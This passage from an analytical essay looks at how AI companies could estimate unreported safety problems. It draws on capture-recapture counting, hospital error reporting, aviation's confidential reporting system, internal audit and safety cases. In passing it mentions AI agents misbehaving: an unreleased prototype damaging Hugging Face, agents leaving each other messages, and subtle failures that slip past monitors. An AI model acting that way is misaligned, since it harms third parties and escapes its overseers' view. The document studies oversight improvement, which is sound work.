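Together the two channels found 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

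*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula and lists its assumptions. The two sources must be independent, and researchers must be able to tell when two records describe the same case. Every case must have the same chance of being found, and no case may enter or leave the group during the count.

An AI company would have the most trouble meeting the assumption that every case is equally likely to be found. A model that crashes a server will probably trigger an alert and irritate the engineer who has to fix it, while a model that gives up on a task too early may do neither. Suppose there were 100 conspicuous cases and another 100 too subtle for either monitoring or staff to notice. Monitoring could find 40 of the conspicuous cases and staff 30, with 12 found by both. The company would then estimate a total of 100 cases and not know that it had missed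 the 100 subtle ones.

The estimate is also too low if finding a problem through one channel leads to finding it through the other, as when an alert prompts an engineer to file a report. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* suggests that this happens with French hospital records, because the doctors who enter a diagnosis often also notify the disease registers. It recommends using at least three sources.

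Staff can also raise the estimate by not reporting cases that they know the monitor has already flagged. If they left out six such cases, their reports would fall from 30 to 24 and the overlap from 12 to 6, and the estimated total would rise to 160 (40 × 24 ÷ 6).

*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a method that gives a lower bound on whooping cough cases, because the researchers expected doctors to be less likely to test for and report mild ones. A company that suspects that both its channels mainly catch easily noticed failures should likewise treat 100 as a minimum.

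*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the components that pass on log records, so some actions went missing from the logs. A separate ledger recorded the true count. The method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target.

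Besides the two activity logs, the method needed a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each session. Without that record, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the 277 runs. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no visible change. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before, so an auditor could not have told from the result that it was unreliable.

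Those experiments counted actions missing from logs, which is easier than counting worries that people dismissed. But the experiments suggest that a third source is most useful when it covers something the other two don't. Outsiders may be that source. Researchers outside OpenAI brought the German wiki to public attention.

### Why better teams can report more mistakes

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson was studying how hospital teams learn, and she expected better-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Her 1996 paper covered eight units at two teaching hospitals, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their managers and teams in a survey.

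The investigators detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. They detected more in units whose nurse managers were rated better at coaching their staff. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. In support of this, coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, except in one unit.

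Edmondson studied only eight units, and she acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. The open units may have made fewer mistakes, more, or about the same. Her study is a reason to distrust a low count of reports, but it can't show that a high count means good care.

NASA's national reporting system for aviation received a record of more than 100,000 reports in 2023. NASA called this a "positive indication" of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but an organization that treats a rise in reports as a sign of openness and a fall as a sign of safety cannot use the count to detect a problem.

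Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness because they depend on how willing people are to report, how much a system is used and how often its use causes harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programs are more visible in its records. This caution also applies to OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents.

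A company can estimate how many of its problems go unreported by comparing internal reports with an independent check. Suppose one team files 30 reports in a year, and auditors who read a sample of its transcripts estimate that it had 40 problems. Another team files 5 reports, and the auditors estimate 50 problems. By these estimates, the first team reported 75% of its problems and the second reported 10%. A director who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that the second team had one-sixth as many problems as the first.

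### Six remedies

Some measures would help a company count its misses, and others would prevent some of them. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Remedy | Best evidence for it | Known use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of decisions not to escalate | No direct test, though auditors need such a log to draw a sample | OpenAI's monitor rates the coding sessions it reads; no known log of staff decisions |
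| Planted test cases | They measure the catch rate directly, but no AI company has published a trial on its staff | OpenAI has tested a monitor on situations where a model had misbehaved before |
| Confidential reporting | Fifty years of use in aviation | Internal channels, but no widely used shared system |
| Internal audit | Studies in other industries link it to stronger controls and less fraud | None apparent as of 2024 |
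| Outside access to raw material | Outsiders have corrected a company's account and added facts to another's | OpenAI and Anthropic, within limits |
| Safety cases | Decades of use in nuclear power and other industries | Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks; OpenAI has guidelines for them |

A log of decisions not to escalate could have one line per entry, recording what someone noticed, who decided to leave it and why. At three minutes each, logging the 884 changes that the first screen held back would take about 44 hours a year, so the time required is a weak objection. Legal risk is a stronger one, because a line such as "network scan, expected, no action" could become evidence in a lawsuit like California's.

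The log would also contain the names of staff whose judgment turned out to be wrong. If managers punish them, other staff will learn to forward even changes they think are harmless. In the first example, if staff forwarded all 20 serious changes and 60% of the harmless ones to protect themselves, the reviewers would receive 608 cases instead of 116. A company could reduce this risk by letting only auditors read the log and by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake, though staff would have to believe the promise.

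Planted cases test whether anyone notices a problem at all, which a log can't show. Suppose auditors slip 20 altered transcripts into testers' ordinary work, and 14 of them reach the reviewers. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The auditors would have to withdraw the fakes before anyone delayed a launch over them, and some testers would resent the trick. Planted faults also tend to resemble faults people have already thought of, so the catch rate for new kinds of failure may be lower.

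### What aviation did

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. The crew told United's new reporting program, which warned other United pilots. There was no way to warn TWA pilots, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*.

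The Federal Aviation Administration wanted a national reporting system but realized that pilots wouldn't admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so it paid NASA to run one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA removes identifying details from each report, warns the relevant authorities about hazards, and publishes what it learns. Pilots who report a violation can avoid a penalty if they meet certain conditions, such as filing within 10 days, according to NASA (2016). The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

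NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has sent out over 8,150 alerts. It calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Aviation's experience is therefore good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when someone they trust protects them, but weaker evidence of how much safer this makes flying.

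AI companies' internal hotlines resemble United's program before the TWA crash in that they aren't set up to warn other companies. California now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI. An engineer who sees agents leaving each other messages has no established way to warn a competitor's engineers. NASA lists other weaknesses of internal systems, including that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad.

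Reporters' anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but perhaps six people have read the transcripts from a particular training run, and their managers could guess who had filed a report even without a name on it. A shared reporting system would probably have to delay some reports or remove details from them, which would make them less useful as warnings. It would also need someone to fill NASA's role, trusted by staff and companies and with no power to fine either.

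### Auditors inside the company and out

Internal audit is a permanent team that reports to the board of directors instead of senior management and checks whether a company's risk management works. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that such a team could attend safety meetings, question how a company chooses its tests, and take complaints from whistleblowers. Such a team would also be a natural choice to examine the 300 screened-out cases.

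As far as Schuett could tell from public information, no frontier developer had an internal audit team as of 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that some companies' policies mentioned neither internal nor external audits. Anthropic has since committed to third-party audits, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index also found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

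The studies Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. That link may arise because well-run companies are more likely to pay for auditors. The fraud findings also may not carry over to AI companies, since fraud usually leaves a trail in the accounts and an ignored transcript does not. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can capture it, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

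*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes how concerns reach senior staff. Governance audits are the cheapest because auditors mostly interview people and read documents, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had left known security flaws unrepaired. An auditor who read only a company's escalation policy could similarly miss whether staff follow it.

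Formal audits often last several weeks and take time from the safety staff they are meant to help. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company employ its own chief auditor, who can see the most sensitive material, and bring in outside specialists as needed.

How much outsiders get to see varies considerably. Gomez and colleagues write that in METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, the assurance came mainly from the company's responses to detailed assumptions, without direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' transcripts themselves, though OpenAI had chosen the dates and topics.

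Companies have reasons to limit access. Transcripts can contain customers' private conversations or research secrets, and putting a copy on an outsider's laptop adds to the risk of theft. Investigators could read the material on the company's own machines for a limited time. Letting them draw their own random sample of the concerns that staff had dismissed would be a bigger improvement. No AI developer is known to have offered that.

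### Making the team prove it is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. With a safety case, the team that wants to go ahead has to show why it should, so a worried tester no longer has to prove that something is wrong. The product team that gave its coding model twelve hours to work instead of one would have to explain why the longer run was safe, and could not just answer that nobody had seen a problem.

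This would have helped the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch. But a team that writes its own safety case still chooses which hazards to discuss, and someone has to decide which changes need a safety case. If every small update needed one, teams would soon be copying old arguments into new documents. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what a company was going to do anyway.

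Feakins, Habli and Morgan think safety cases for frontier AI are already at risk of this (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In other industries, engineers begin the safety argument while they design a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. Under most proposals for AI, developers would start when a finished model is ready for release, and would argue that it is safe because testers couldn't find anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash during testing.

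The attack on Hugging Face supports their criticism, because a safety case that OpenAI had to write only before a launch would not have covered the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage.
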